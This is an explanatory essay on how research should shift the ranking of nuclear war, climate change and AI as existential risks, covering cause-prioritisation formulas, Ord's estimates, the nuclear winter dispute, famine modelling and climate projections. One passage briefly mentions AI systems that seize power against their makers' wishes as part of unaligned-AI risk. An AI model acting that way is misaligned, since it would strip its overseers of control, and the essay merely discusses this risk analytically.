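# Prioritising nuclear war, climate change and AI risk: how far new research should change the ranking

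## What does it mean to rank nuclear war, climate change and AI?

Nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each cause harm on a global scale. Governments, charities and individuals have limited money and time to spend on reducing these risks, so they have to choose between them. Many people already have a ranking. A donor may give to AI safety research because AI seems the most dangerous, and a graduate may have turned down a climate job for the same reason. Suppose new research then indicates that smoke from a nuclear war would ruin harvests for longer than earlier models showed. Whether the donor should move the money or the graduate should apply elsewhere depends on what their rankings compare, and people who rank these risks often don't specify this.

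Much of the explicit work on this question comes from effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and professionals who use evidence and argument to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar or hour. They use the term "cause prioritisation" for comparing whole problems, rather than single charities, to decide which should get the next unit of money or work. A leading example is *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and now ranks risks from advanced AI among the most pressing problems. According to its analysis, the problem someone works on may be the biggest factor in how much good their career does.

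### Catastrophic and existential risks

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a world scale, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, after which the survivors can still rebuild. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a paper that sorts the possible harms of AI by severity, sets the threshold at about 10% of the population and lists the Black Death and the 1918 influenza among past cases. The threshold is loose, since the influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, roughly 3 to 6% of those then alive.

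An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2002. Toby Ord, another philosopher, includes three outcomes under it: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. The death toll alone does not determine whether an event is existential. A war that killed most of humanity would not be existential if civilisation later recovered, but a permanent totalitarian regime could be, even if it killed comparatively few people. Ord calls something an "existential risk factor" if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one, even if it might not cause one itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies that idea to existing AI systems, and it fits climate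 change and limited nuclear wars equally well.

Researchers have not settled on an exact definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several definitions and asks, among other things, whether the loss that matters is one of potential or of expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Two researchers who both write "1 in 1,000" may therefore mean different events.

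The classic argument for separating the two kinds of risk comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the larger gap between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the gap between 99% and 100% was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so killing the last 1% would also prevent nearly all of civilisation's possible history. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. People who care little about total happiness could reach the same verdict, because the highest achievements in science, art and justice probably lie ahead.

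Two donors can agree on every probability and still rank dangers differently if only one of them gives weight to later generations. Suppose that over a century an epidemic has a 10% chance of killing one billion people, with recovery certain afterwards, and an asteroid has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion. The expected toll among people now alive is 100 million for the epidemic and 80 million for the asteroid, so the epidemic ranks higher. If later generations count too, the asteroid ranks far higher, because it could prevent all of them from existing. A deliberately simple calculation in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts their number at a million, assuming one generation a century for 100 million years.

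Only a minority of people who have not thought about the question before share Parfit's view. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of the comparison, with 80% in place of 99%, to a British sample. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% judged the step from near-extinction to extinction the larger one. The share rose to 50% among participants asked to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% among those who read that survivors' descendants would live in a far better world. The priority of existential over merely catastrophic risk therefore depends on beliefs about how long and how good the future will be, which a new climate model or warhead count would not change.

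### From danger to the value of extra work

Even a donor who is sure which danger is greatest does not yet know where to give. What the donor needs is the good that one more dollar would do. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the usual way of breaking that quantity into parts, and 80,000 Hours put it in a form that people can calculate with:

> good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

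| Factor | Question | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How much better would the world be without the problem? | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability | How much of the problem would more effort solve? | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How far would an extra dollar enlarge the present effort? | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

Multiplying the factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. For a career decision, the measure is the good done per extra person.

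Neglectedness is the simplest to compute. If a field already spends R dollars a year, one more dollar enlarges it by 100/R per cent, so a field a tenth the size scores ten times higher. 80,000 Hours calls tractability "solvability" and measures it as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling resources would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives rough figures of 10 to 100% where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where it is slow. A one-in-ten chance of solving the whole remaining problem counts the same as being certain to solve 10% of it.

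Thinking in doublings is useful because returns diminish as people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours judges that returns most likely fall off logarithmically, so each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. If that share is f and current resources are R dollars, the next dollar solves about 1.44 × f/R of the problem. The constant 1.44 (one divided by the natural logarithm of 2) is the same for every problem, so a comparison needs only scale times f, divided by R.

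Suppose problem A carries a 1 in 100 chance of existential catastrophe and already attracts $10 billion a year, while problem B carries a 1 in 1,000 chance and attracts $10 million. Suppose also that doubling the effort on either problem would remove 1% of its risk. For A, a further $10 billion buys a reduction of 1 in 10,000; for B, a further $10 million buys a reduction of 1 in 100,000. A dollar spent on B therefore reduces risk by a hundred times as much, even though B is only a tenth as dangerous. This result depends on the assumption that the two problems are equally tractable. If doubling the work on B would remove only 0.01% of its risk, a dollar would achieve the same reduction on either problem. Tractability is typically the hardest of the three factors to estimate because it requires forecasting the results of work that nobody has done yet.

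How broadly a problem is defined can also change its ranking. By the figures in 80,000 Hours' guide, philanthropists spend $6–10 billion a year on climate change, all climate finance comes to about $1.6 trillion, and around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and keeping them in check). Dividing the danger of extreme warming by all spending on solar farms, and the danger of AI by the salaries of those thousand specialists, would compare a broad effort with a narrow one. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to beat broad ones in this framework, and that scale and neglectedness must describe the same problem. It usually counts only effort aimed directly at a problem, and accounts for the useful by-products of other work by lowering tractability. It adds that neglect is a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad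 reasons. The essay *Against neglectedness* goes further and argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight overall.

The marginal value of funding can change even when the risk does not, so a donor who tracks only the probability of nuclear war can miss this. *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk by Ord, describes how work on nuclear peace and arms reduction lost about 45% of its funding when the MacArthur Foundation withdrew. If everything else had stayed equal, the formula would make the next dollar about 80% more valuable than before. Everything else probably did not stay equal, since nuclear experts had to leave for other careers and a depleted field may use new money less well.

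### Ord's estimates of 2020

Most later arguments about the three risks start from the figures in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning roughly AI whose aims conflict with human values. These figures are Ord's best guesses after weighing the research, usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and not the output of a model. Ord presented them as showing the right order of magnitude and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

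Taken at face value, that margin leaves AI ranked first. AI's risk ranges from about 1 in 30 to 3 in 10, while nuclear war and climate change each reach 3 in 1,000 at most, so the lowest figure for AI is about eleven times the highest for either of the others. The tie between nuclear war and climate change is much less informative, because any risk between about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 300 rounds to 1 in 1,000. Two risks with that estimate could differ almost tenfold.

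Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, doubted that anyone could know these quantities to within a factor of three, and thought that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude might remain appropriate even after years of study. Errors that large could eliminate the gap between AI and nuclear war. If the AI figure is ten times too high and the nuclear figure ten times too low, both risks are 1 in 100. Aird also could not tell what Ord's 1 in 10 for AI covers. It might include only systems that seize power against their makers' wishes, or also systems that obey a malicious owner, make catastrophic mistakes, or unsettle the balance between nuclear powers as a side effect. On the narrower reading, total risk from AI would be higher than Ord's number.

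Aird also noted that the figures mainly concern scale, a caveat that people who quote them tend to omit. The hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war is a difference in danger, and it implies a hundredfold difference in the value of a donation only if the two problems are equally tractable and neglected.

### What a new study can change

A study may change the estimated probability of a catastrophe, the value of extra work on the problem, or the actual allocation of money and careers. A change in one of these does not necessarily lead to a change in the next.

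An estimate of a risk can change because the risk itself changes or because we learn more about it. Ord illustrates both with climate change. Efforts to cut emissions lowered the risk. Separately, scientists narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which made extreme warming look less likely than people had feared. Both developments lower the estimate, but only the cut in emissions is also evidence that climate work succeeds, and therefore that more of it would be tractable.

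In the simplest case, halving the probability of a catastrophe halves the value of the next dollar spent on preventing it. A study can also change that value without changing the probability, for instance by showing that a favoured safeguard fails. Aird's *Crucial questions for longtermists* lists several questions that bear on how far to prioritise AI, including how high the existential risk is, how hard AI safety is, and whether others would handle the problem adequately anyway. These correspond closely to scale, tractability and neglectedness, and a paper on either of the last two could matter as much as a new risk estimate.

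The allocation is even further removed. It depends on a person's skills, what other funders are doing, and how large a difference someone requires before acting. It also depends on whether the aim is to find the single best use of one more dollar or the best spread for a whole community. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, so halving a probability lowers a problem's score by 0.6 points. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking when the gap is at least four points, a hundredfold difference, and treats three points or fewer as a close call. Bayesian updating, the rule for combining new evidence with what a person already believed, determines how far one study should move the probability.

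Ordinary people's priorities do not seem to follow their stated probabilities closely either. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million, which lowered their median threshold for extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. But the two groups gave similar answers when they were then asked to divide limited resources between extinction risks and things like health care and education. The experiment changed people's threshold for action rather than their estimate of the risk, so it is only indirect evidence about how a new risk study would affect their priorities.

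Some would say that the precise figures hardly matter, because unaligned AI and engineered pandemics would deserve more attention than they get even if the risks were well below Ord's numbers. *Critical review of The Precipice* rejects this argument, partly because Ord's central thesis, that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high risk, holds only if the high numbers are right. That is true of the thesis, but a donor could accept much lower estimates, give up the thesis, and still have good reason to give next year's money to the same cause.

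## Could nuclear war end civilisation?

A nuclear war would become an existential catastrophe only after a long chain of events. States would have to fire enough nuclear weapons at each other, and hit enough cities, to start enormous fires. The smoke would have to rise above the rain clouds and stay there long enough to ruin harvests around the world. The famine would then have to bring down civilisation, and the survivors would have to die out or never rebuild. Researchers have put figures on most of these steps, but the later the step, the less evidence they have.

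### The chance of a nuclear war

80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, a problem profile for people choosing careers, lists the estimates the organisation could find from 2000 onwards. They come from surveys of experts, the forecasting website Metaculus, and superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts.

| Event | Chance per year | Chance by 2100 | Who gave the estimate |
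|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 0.54% | 33% | Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament |
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 0.61% | 37% | Experts in the same tournament |
| Nuclear attack | 2.21% | 82% | Lugar expert survey, 2005 |
| Nuclear war | 1.00% | 53% | Applied Physics Laboratory, 2021 |
| A state's detonation kills at least one person | 0.40% | 26% | Good Judgment Inc, 2018 |
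| Detonation as an act of war | 0.92% | 50% | Metaculus, 2024 |
| Nuclear exchange | 0.28% | 19% | Metaculus, 2024 |
| A nuclear war kills at least a million people | 0.39% | 26% | Global Catastrophic Risks Survey, 2008 |

80,000 Hours puts the typical range of estimates for the annual chance of nuclear war at about 0.25% to 2.5%, which implies a 20–80% chance of some kind of nuclear war this century. It suspects that anything above 1% is a little high for an average year, and its own estimate for the next hundred years is 20–50%.

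This spread seems to come at least as much from who answered, and when, as from differences in what they were asked about. A war that kills a million people should be much rarer than a detonation that kills one person, yet those two rows have almost the same probability.

History does not narrow the range much either. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the annual chance of such use had been 0.5% throughout, the chance of 80 years without it would have been 67%. At 1% a year the figure is 45%, and at the Lugar survey's 2.21% it is 17%. The record is therefore only mild evidence against the highest estimates. Near misses suggest a higher risk, but they are hard to turn into a percentage. In October 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine, cut off from radio traffic, wanted to launch a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, refused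 to authorise it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov refused to report a warning of five incoming American missiles because he suspected, correctly, that it was false.

### Weapons and targets

Most of the estimates above cover a nuclear conflict of any size, but the consequences depend heavily on how large it is. Nine states hold about 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 in 1986. Thousands of these are retired and awaiting dismantlement, but the number not retired has grown since about 2017. China accounts for much of the growth. It had about 500 warheads in 2024, and US defence analysts think it could pass 1,000 by 2030. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, capped each side at 1,550 deployed weapons, but it ran only until February 2026 and had no provision for a further extension. A successor would require new negotiations and the approval of two-thirds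 of the US Senate. 80,000 Hours points out that the same tensions drive both the chance of war and the number of weapons. If a nuclear war happens, it may well follow an arms build-up.

The choice of targets is harder to predict than the number of warheads. A city has far more to burn than the open cropland around a missile silo. The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it does not plan to threaten civilian populations on purpose, but many military targets are in or near cities, and the policy might not survive the first days of a war. Ossoff (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, complained that climate studies of nuclear war rest on debatable assumptions about how states would use the weapons, and called for climate scientists to work with military strategists.

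Luisa Rodriguez tried something like this in 2019 at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement. Rodriguez expected a first strike to target the other side's nuclear forces, with around 1,300 weapons if the US struck first or around 1,100 if Russia did. If Russia used nuclear weapons at all, Rodriguez put the chance that it would attack American cities at between 7% and 81%. The range for American attacks on Russian cities was 5% to 59%, so these estimates give little indication of whether either side would attack cities.

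Rodriguez combined these guesses with published estimates of how much smoke cities produce, and estimated that a US–Russia war would produce about 31 million tonnes of smoke, with a 90% interval of 14 to 68 million. Published work on nuclear winter suggests that 50 million tonnes or more would be catastrophic for agriculture. Rodriguez put the chance of reaching that level at about 11%, up from just under 1% in the first version of the analysis. After comments from readers, Rodriguez had corrected three errors in the formulas, allowed for several bombs falling on one large city, and counted military targets near population centres. These changes raised the central estimate by about half, from 20 to 30 million tonnes, but they raised the chance of reaching 50 million more than tenfold. Anyone who had used the original 1% to justify moving money away from nuclear risk would have had to reconsider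 within months.

### The dispute over nuclear winter

Rodriguez assumed for the sake of the calculation that the nuclear winter models are right, which is a large assumption. Nuclear winter is the cooling and crop failure caused when soot from burning cities reaches the stratosphere. Rain removes most soot from the lower atmosphere within a couple of months, but the stratosphere is above the weather. Soot there absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it, rises further and can block light for years.

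Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and their colleagues have done most of the modern work on how nuclear war would affect the climate. They often model a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's cities. Across several models, they find that such a war would lower global temperatures by about 1 to 2°C for 3 to 10 years.

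Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, assumed 5 million tonnes of soot for this war. They calculated this figure by multiplying several quantities, including population density, the flammable material per person, the area each bomb would burn (13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima), the share of the fuel that would catch fire and the soot each tonne would give off. They also assumed that rain removes 20% of the soot. They placed the soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up, based on simulations of smoke from the wartime bombing of Hamburg and from a Canadian forest fire in 2001. In their model, the stratospheric soot takes 8.7 years to fall to about 37% of its starting amount. The modelled soot lowers average surface temperatures to their coldest in a thousand years, shortens growing seasons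 by up to 40 days in years two to five, and causes a loss of 20–50% of the ozone over populated areas.

*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, modelled the same war and simulated the fires themselves. It found that the fires would produce about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, the vast majority of which would stay below 12 kilometres. The cooling was between 0 and 0.5°C, mostly near the Arctic, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

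The two groups disagree much less about climate than these results suggest. When the Los Alamos team put 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the upper troposphere in its model, as Mills and colleagues had done, it got roughly the same cooling as the earlier studies. Hess, a retired atmospheric scientist, compared the two papers in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) and noted that both used the same global climate model. The groups disagree about how much soot the fires would make and how high it would go, both of which depend heavily on whether a burning city becomes a firestorm.

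In a firestorm, many separate fires merge into one column of rising air that draws wind inwards. Evidence from the Second World War suggests that a firestorm needs at least 4 grams of burnable material per square centimetre, light winds, and half the buildings alight at once. Los Alamos, as a weapons laboratory, was reluctant to model an attack on a foreign city, so the team used a suburb of Atlanta for which it had detailed data. In a published comment, Robock, Toon and a colleague calculated that the suburb held only 0.14 grams of burnable material per square centimetre in the target area and 0.91 grams across the whole simulated area. Toon's earlier estimates for the top 50 urban targets in India and Pakistan range from 12.6 to 94.5 grams. The three critics argue that we can learn nothing about the worst case from a fire with so little fuel.

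The Los Alamos team responded with two new simulations in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). Raising the fuel to 4 grams per square centimetre roughly doubled the soot, but raising it to 72 grams increased the soot only about sixfold, because a very intense fire uses up oxygen faster than fresh air can flow in. They also said that their assumption that all the burnt fuel turned into soot probably overstates the amount by a factor of 10 to 100. They agreed that their fire was not a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because these are mostly concrete, unlike Hiroshima, which was largely wooden, and concrete buildings knocked down by the blast would bury much of what could burn.

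Robock and colleagues also objected that the Los Alamos team's simulation assumed dry air. When moist air rises over a fire, its water vapour condenses and releases heat that carries the smoke higher. Clouds formed this way lifted smoke from the 2017 wildfires in British Columbia into the stratosphere. The Los Alamos team accepted that the point needed more research, but noted that the same clouds make rain, which might wash out more of the smoke than the 20% that Mills and colleagues assumed.

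Redfern, Lundquist, Toon and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, tested the effect of weather directly by simulating fires 2 and 4 kilometres in radius under different wind, humidity and air stability. Humidity made the most difference. Smoke rose higher in more humid air and stayed lower in faster winds. This supports Robock's point that simulations that assume dry air understate how high smoke would rise. The study does not show how much soot would stay up there, because its model did not include rain removing smoke. The simulated fuel load, 1.3 grams per square centimetre, was also well below the firestorm threshold.

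Another objection was that the Los Alamos team simulated 40 minutes of fire, while the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours. The team replied that light material such as paper burns first, and that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere rises then. Slower-burning things like furniture would then smoulder without enough heat to lift their smoke very far.

The most useful evidence comes from another laboratory, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where Wagman and colleagues (2020) modelled both the fire plumes and the climate for *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. As ZME Science reported, they found that fires in dense urban areas would cool the planet by about 1 to 1.5°C, while fires confined to suburbs would have little or no effect. One team came close to both rival answers by changing what the bombs set alight. The cooling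 influence in their model also faded in about four years, sooner than Mills and colleagues had found.

It is still unclear how much of a modern city would burn. Robock's group was right to criticise the original paper for using a suburb of Atlanta to represent central Karachi or Mumbai. The later simulations partly answer that criticism, but outside researchers have struggled to check them because the Los Alamos code and data are not easily available. Robock and Toon's group assumed the height of the smoke instead of simulating the fires that would lift it. Surveys of buildings and burn tests on modern materials would probably do more to resolve the question than another run of a climate model.

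Counting papers is a bad way to judge the dispute, because Robock or Toon is an author of six of the nine papers estimating the cooling on a list cited by 80,000 Hours. Critics note that Robock and Toon believe fear of nuclear winter keeps the world safe. The US defence and energy departments, which funded the Los Alamos study, also have some reason to prefer a small effect. 80,000 Hours guesses that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, and that the hundred-weapon war would cause between zero and 2°C of cooling.

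A National Academies committee, convened at the request of the US Congress, could not settle the question either. Its report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), divides the problem into six stages, from the choice of weapons and targets to the effects on society, and considers four scenarios ranging from a single detonation to large exchanges. The committee found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage. It recommended that US agencies support a model intercomparison, in which independent teams run the same scenarios and compare their results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. Ross (2025) reported for the Arms Control Association, in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, that scientists remained divided after the report appeared. The United Nations' own Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War had invited contributions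 from researchers by early 2026.

### From cooling to famine

In 2022 members of Robock and Toon's group, working with crop and fishery scientists, estimated how much food would be left after six hypothetical nuclear wars. They took the amount of soot as given, so the dispute about fires applies fully to their results. The maximum cooling, averaged over the world's cropland, ranged from 1.5°C in the smallest war to 14.8°C in the largest.

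| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
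| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war of the United States and its allies against Russia that also reaches China. Three to four years after that last war, the main crops provide about 90% fewer calories.

The average person ate about 2,310 kilocalories a day in 2010. With 47 million tonnes of soot, that would fall by about half, to roughly 1,170, if farmers kept their livestock and everyone shared the remaining food equally. With 150 million tonnes, it would fall by about four-fifths, to roughly 430. People need about 1,910 on average to keep up normal activity, and on less than about 1,145 they would lose weight quickly and die even if they rested. Food supplies would also differ widely between countries. In the largest war, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their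 people, while Australia and New Zealand would do much better and probably receive large numbers of refugees.

These death tolls depend heavily on what people do. The modellers assumed that all international food trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses. In the smallest war, the assumption about trade matters more than the cooling. According to the same model, ending trade in 2010 without a war would have left about 5% of the world's population, roughly 350 million people, without enough food. The figure in the first row, 255 million, is lower only because the modellers let people eat half of the grain that now goes to animals. If food were shared equally, there would still be enough for everyone after the hundred-weapon war.

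After the largest war, however, sharing the remaining crops could not make up for a 90% loss. Some researchers argue that if trade continued, rapid changes such as moving crops to warmer regions and growing seaweed could still prevent many, possibly all, of the deaths. That would require governments to cooperate closely just after a nuclear war. The famine model also leaves out factors that would make the famine worse, including the loss of fuel and fertiliser and crop damage from extra ultraviolet light.

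Rodriguez's estimate of the famine after a US–Russia war shows how uncertain these numbers are. Rodriguez expected 5.5 billion deaths from about 31 million tonnes of smoke, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 7.5 billion. Only a few studies then linked smoke to starvation, and Rodriguez had to fit a curve to their results largely by judgement. The table above shows 1.4 to 2.1 billion people without food for similar amounts of soot. The newer model cuts the central estimate by more than half, but it still predicts the worst famine in history.

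### From famine to extinction

The explosions could not kill everyone. An 800-kiloton warhead, a common size on Russian long-range missiles, would kill nearly everybody within 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. 80,000 Hours calculates that covering all the world's urban land would take about 175,000 such warheads, more than fourteen times the number of warheads of every size that now exist. Nearly half of humanity lives outside urban areas. Fallout would be deadly over wide regions but would leave much of the southern hemisphere fairly safe. Hunger and the breakdown of society are therefore more plausible routes to extinction.

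In later work, Rodriguez, in *the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, asked whether survivors could hold on. By collapse Rodriguez meant that nearly all the world's industrial farming, power, water, transport, communications and government fail at the same time for more than six months. The analysis covers three cases and looks about a generation ahead:

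- Half of humanity dies, with no damage to infrastructure or climate. Extinction is "exceedingly unlikely".
- A nuclear war and nuclear winter kill 90%, leaving 800 million people. Extinction is "very unlikely".
- A worse winter combined with biological weapons kills 99.99%, leaving 800,000. Extinction is "fairly unlikely".

Rodriguez argues that perhaps 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and many of them would know how to feed themselves without modern systems. Others would have time to learn, because shops and warehouses would hold enough food and tools to keep a much smaller population alive for between a year and a decade. Models of a US–Russia war also suggest that a nuclear winter would cool the northern hemisphere by 10 to 30°C but the southern hemisphere by 5 to 10°C, so farming could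 continue in places such as New Zealand, Australia and perhaps parts of South America.

Rodriguez took seriously the evidence that modern people are bad at surviving in the wild. The men of the Franklin expedition were well equipped and physically fit, but they starved in the Arctic while Inuit nearby lived by methods the explorers did not know. Rodriguez argued that survivors today would have books, and found in a popular survival handbook nearly all the facts that would have saved several such expeditions. Reading how to hunt a seal is still a long way from being able to do it, as Rodriguez partly conceded by calling these skills hard to learn.

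The numerical argument relies on survivors being scattered. Suppose 8 million people remain, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% risk for each, the chance is 45%, but Rodriguez found it implausible that a group that large would almost certainly die out.

This calculation works only if the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez acknowledged. A drought or a poisoned well affects one valley, but a sunless decade or a new disease could affect every group at once. If there is a 5% chance of a shared disaster that no group can survive, the risk of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Rodriguez's better argument against such a disaster is that no plausible nuclear war would make New Zealand as cold as Russia. Parts of the analysis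 were also done quickly, and the section on radiation took two or three hours. Even so, scientists on the pessimistic side of the nuclear winter debate reach similar conclusions about extinction. Luke Oman, who co-authored a 2007 paper with Robock, estimated a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 that 150 million tonnes of soot would kill everyone.

People could survive a nuclear war without civilisation recovering. Rodriguez set aside the possibility that survivors might stay at a low level of technology indefinitely, end up under a permanent tyranny, or fall to a second catastrophe. 80,000 Hours considered some of these dangers and could not tell whether a nuclear war would raise or lower the risk of later catastrophes. A post-war world might be more vulnerable to a pandemic, or more careful with dangerous technology. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem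 unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department that studies such disasters.

Most of the remaining disagreement about existential risk from nuclear war is about this question. 80,000 Hours thinks there is about a 1 in 10 chance that a nuclear war will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Together, these figures imply that about 1 in 1,000 such wars would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. If Ord accepted the same 1 in 10, the 1 in 1,000 in *The Precipice* would imply about 1 in 100 such wars. Vasco Grilo's 2024 estimate, which covers only extinction, is close to zero.

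Research over the past two decades has therefore changed views of the risk of extinction more than views of the risk of mass death. A famine that kills hundreds of millions or even billions of people remains plausible, and its likelihood depends mainly on which cities burn and whether countries keep trading food. Direct extinction now looks far less likely, because it would take a disaster that reached every surviving group on Earth.

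## Could climate change end civilisation?

Unlike the fallout and cold of a nuclear war, climate change will reach every part of the Earth. To end civilisation, though, warming would have to go much further than most scientists expect, either because people burned enough fossil fuel to cause it or because the warming started some process that continued by itself. The heat would then have to destroy farming almost everywhere, or weaken societies so badly that something else destroyed them.

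The most detailed attempt to put probabilities on these steps is *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead, 2023), a report of more than 400 pages. John Halstead, who helped set up a fund for climate charities, researched it for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, to help people decide where their time and money would do the most good. Halstead had earlier done research for the climate section of Ord's *The Precipice*, but his estimate is far lower than Ord's 1 in 1,000.

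### How much carbon will people burn?

For years, many climate studies used a scenario called RCP8.5, in which emissions keep climbing and warming reaches about 5°C by 2100. Halstead argues that cheaper clean technology and stronger policy have made this very unlikely. The policies of 2022 pointed to a medium-low scenario called RCP4.5, and Halstead's best guess was that the world would decarbonise completely between 2050 and 2080. Forecasters have underestimated clean energy before. A blogger's digest, *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, quotes the report's finding that none of nearly 3,000 models projected that the cost of solar investment would fall by more than 6% a year in the 2010s, when it actually fell by 15% a year.

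There is also less recoverable carbon than some studies assume. Estimates of what people could extract run from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes, but those studies start from 5 or even 10 trillion, mostly in coal. Reaching the top of the estimated range would take underground coal gasification, which turns coal into gas in the ground and has failed commercially for a century. Without it, people could extract about 1.2 trillion tonnes, enough for total warming of roughly 3.5°C. If people burned all 3 trillion tonnes, the most likely warming would be 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.6°C.

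Halstead puts the chance of this worst case at about 1 in 500,000. For it to happen, coal technology would have to improve greatly while solar power, batteries and other clean technologies stalled, and people would have to keep burning coal for about 400 years. The figure comes from a simple model and depends heavily on a guess that, if clean technology stagnated, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning everything. One reviewer thought 1 in 100 was more plausible, which would make the worst case ten times as likely.

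### How hot will it get?

Halstead expected about 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100 under 2022 policies. The report's summary gives about a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. Its chapter on warming gives a slightly lower estimate, with a 5% chance of more than 3.5°C.

A few years earlier, extreme warming had looked much more likely. In 2015 the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of more than 6°C of warming at 11%. Part of the change since then comes from lower expected emissions, and the rest from better estimates of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, put the chance that sensitivity was above 6°C at roughly 5%. By 2021 it had lowered that threshold to 5°C.

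Some of the earlier alarm arose because several studies started with a flat prior, which treats every climate sensitivity up to an arbitrary limit, such as 10 or 20°C, as equally likely before anyone looks at the data. If the data are weak, extreme values keep much of the probability that the prior gave them. Sherwood and colleagues (2020) instead combined modern temperature records, evidence from ancient climates and the physics of processes such as cloud formation. These lines of evidence are partly independent, and a very high sensitivity would have to fit all of them. When they dropped the evidence on physical processes and used a flat prior, the top of their 90% range rose to 6.9°C.

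Warming projections have changed little since Halstead wrote. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects 2.8°C this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully carry out their pledges. This supports Halstead's central figure. But Halstead also expected stronger policies to lower the most likely warming to between 2 and 2.5°C, and so far projections fall in that range mainly when they assume countries keep their pledges.

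### Harvests and incomes

According to the studies Halstead reviews, warming will slow the growth of food production but is unlikely to reverse it. Better technology should raise yields by 25 to 150% by 2050. Even on RCP8.5, with nearly 2.4°C of warming by then, production would be at most 10% lower than in a world without climate change. Halstead estimates that only warming of more than 20°C would wipe out food production in the main growing regions.

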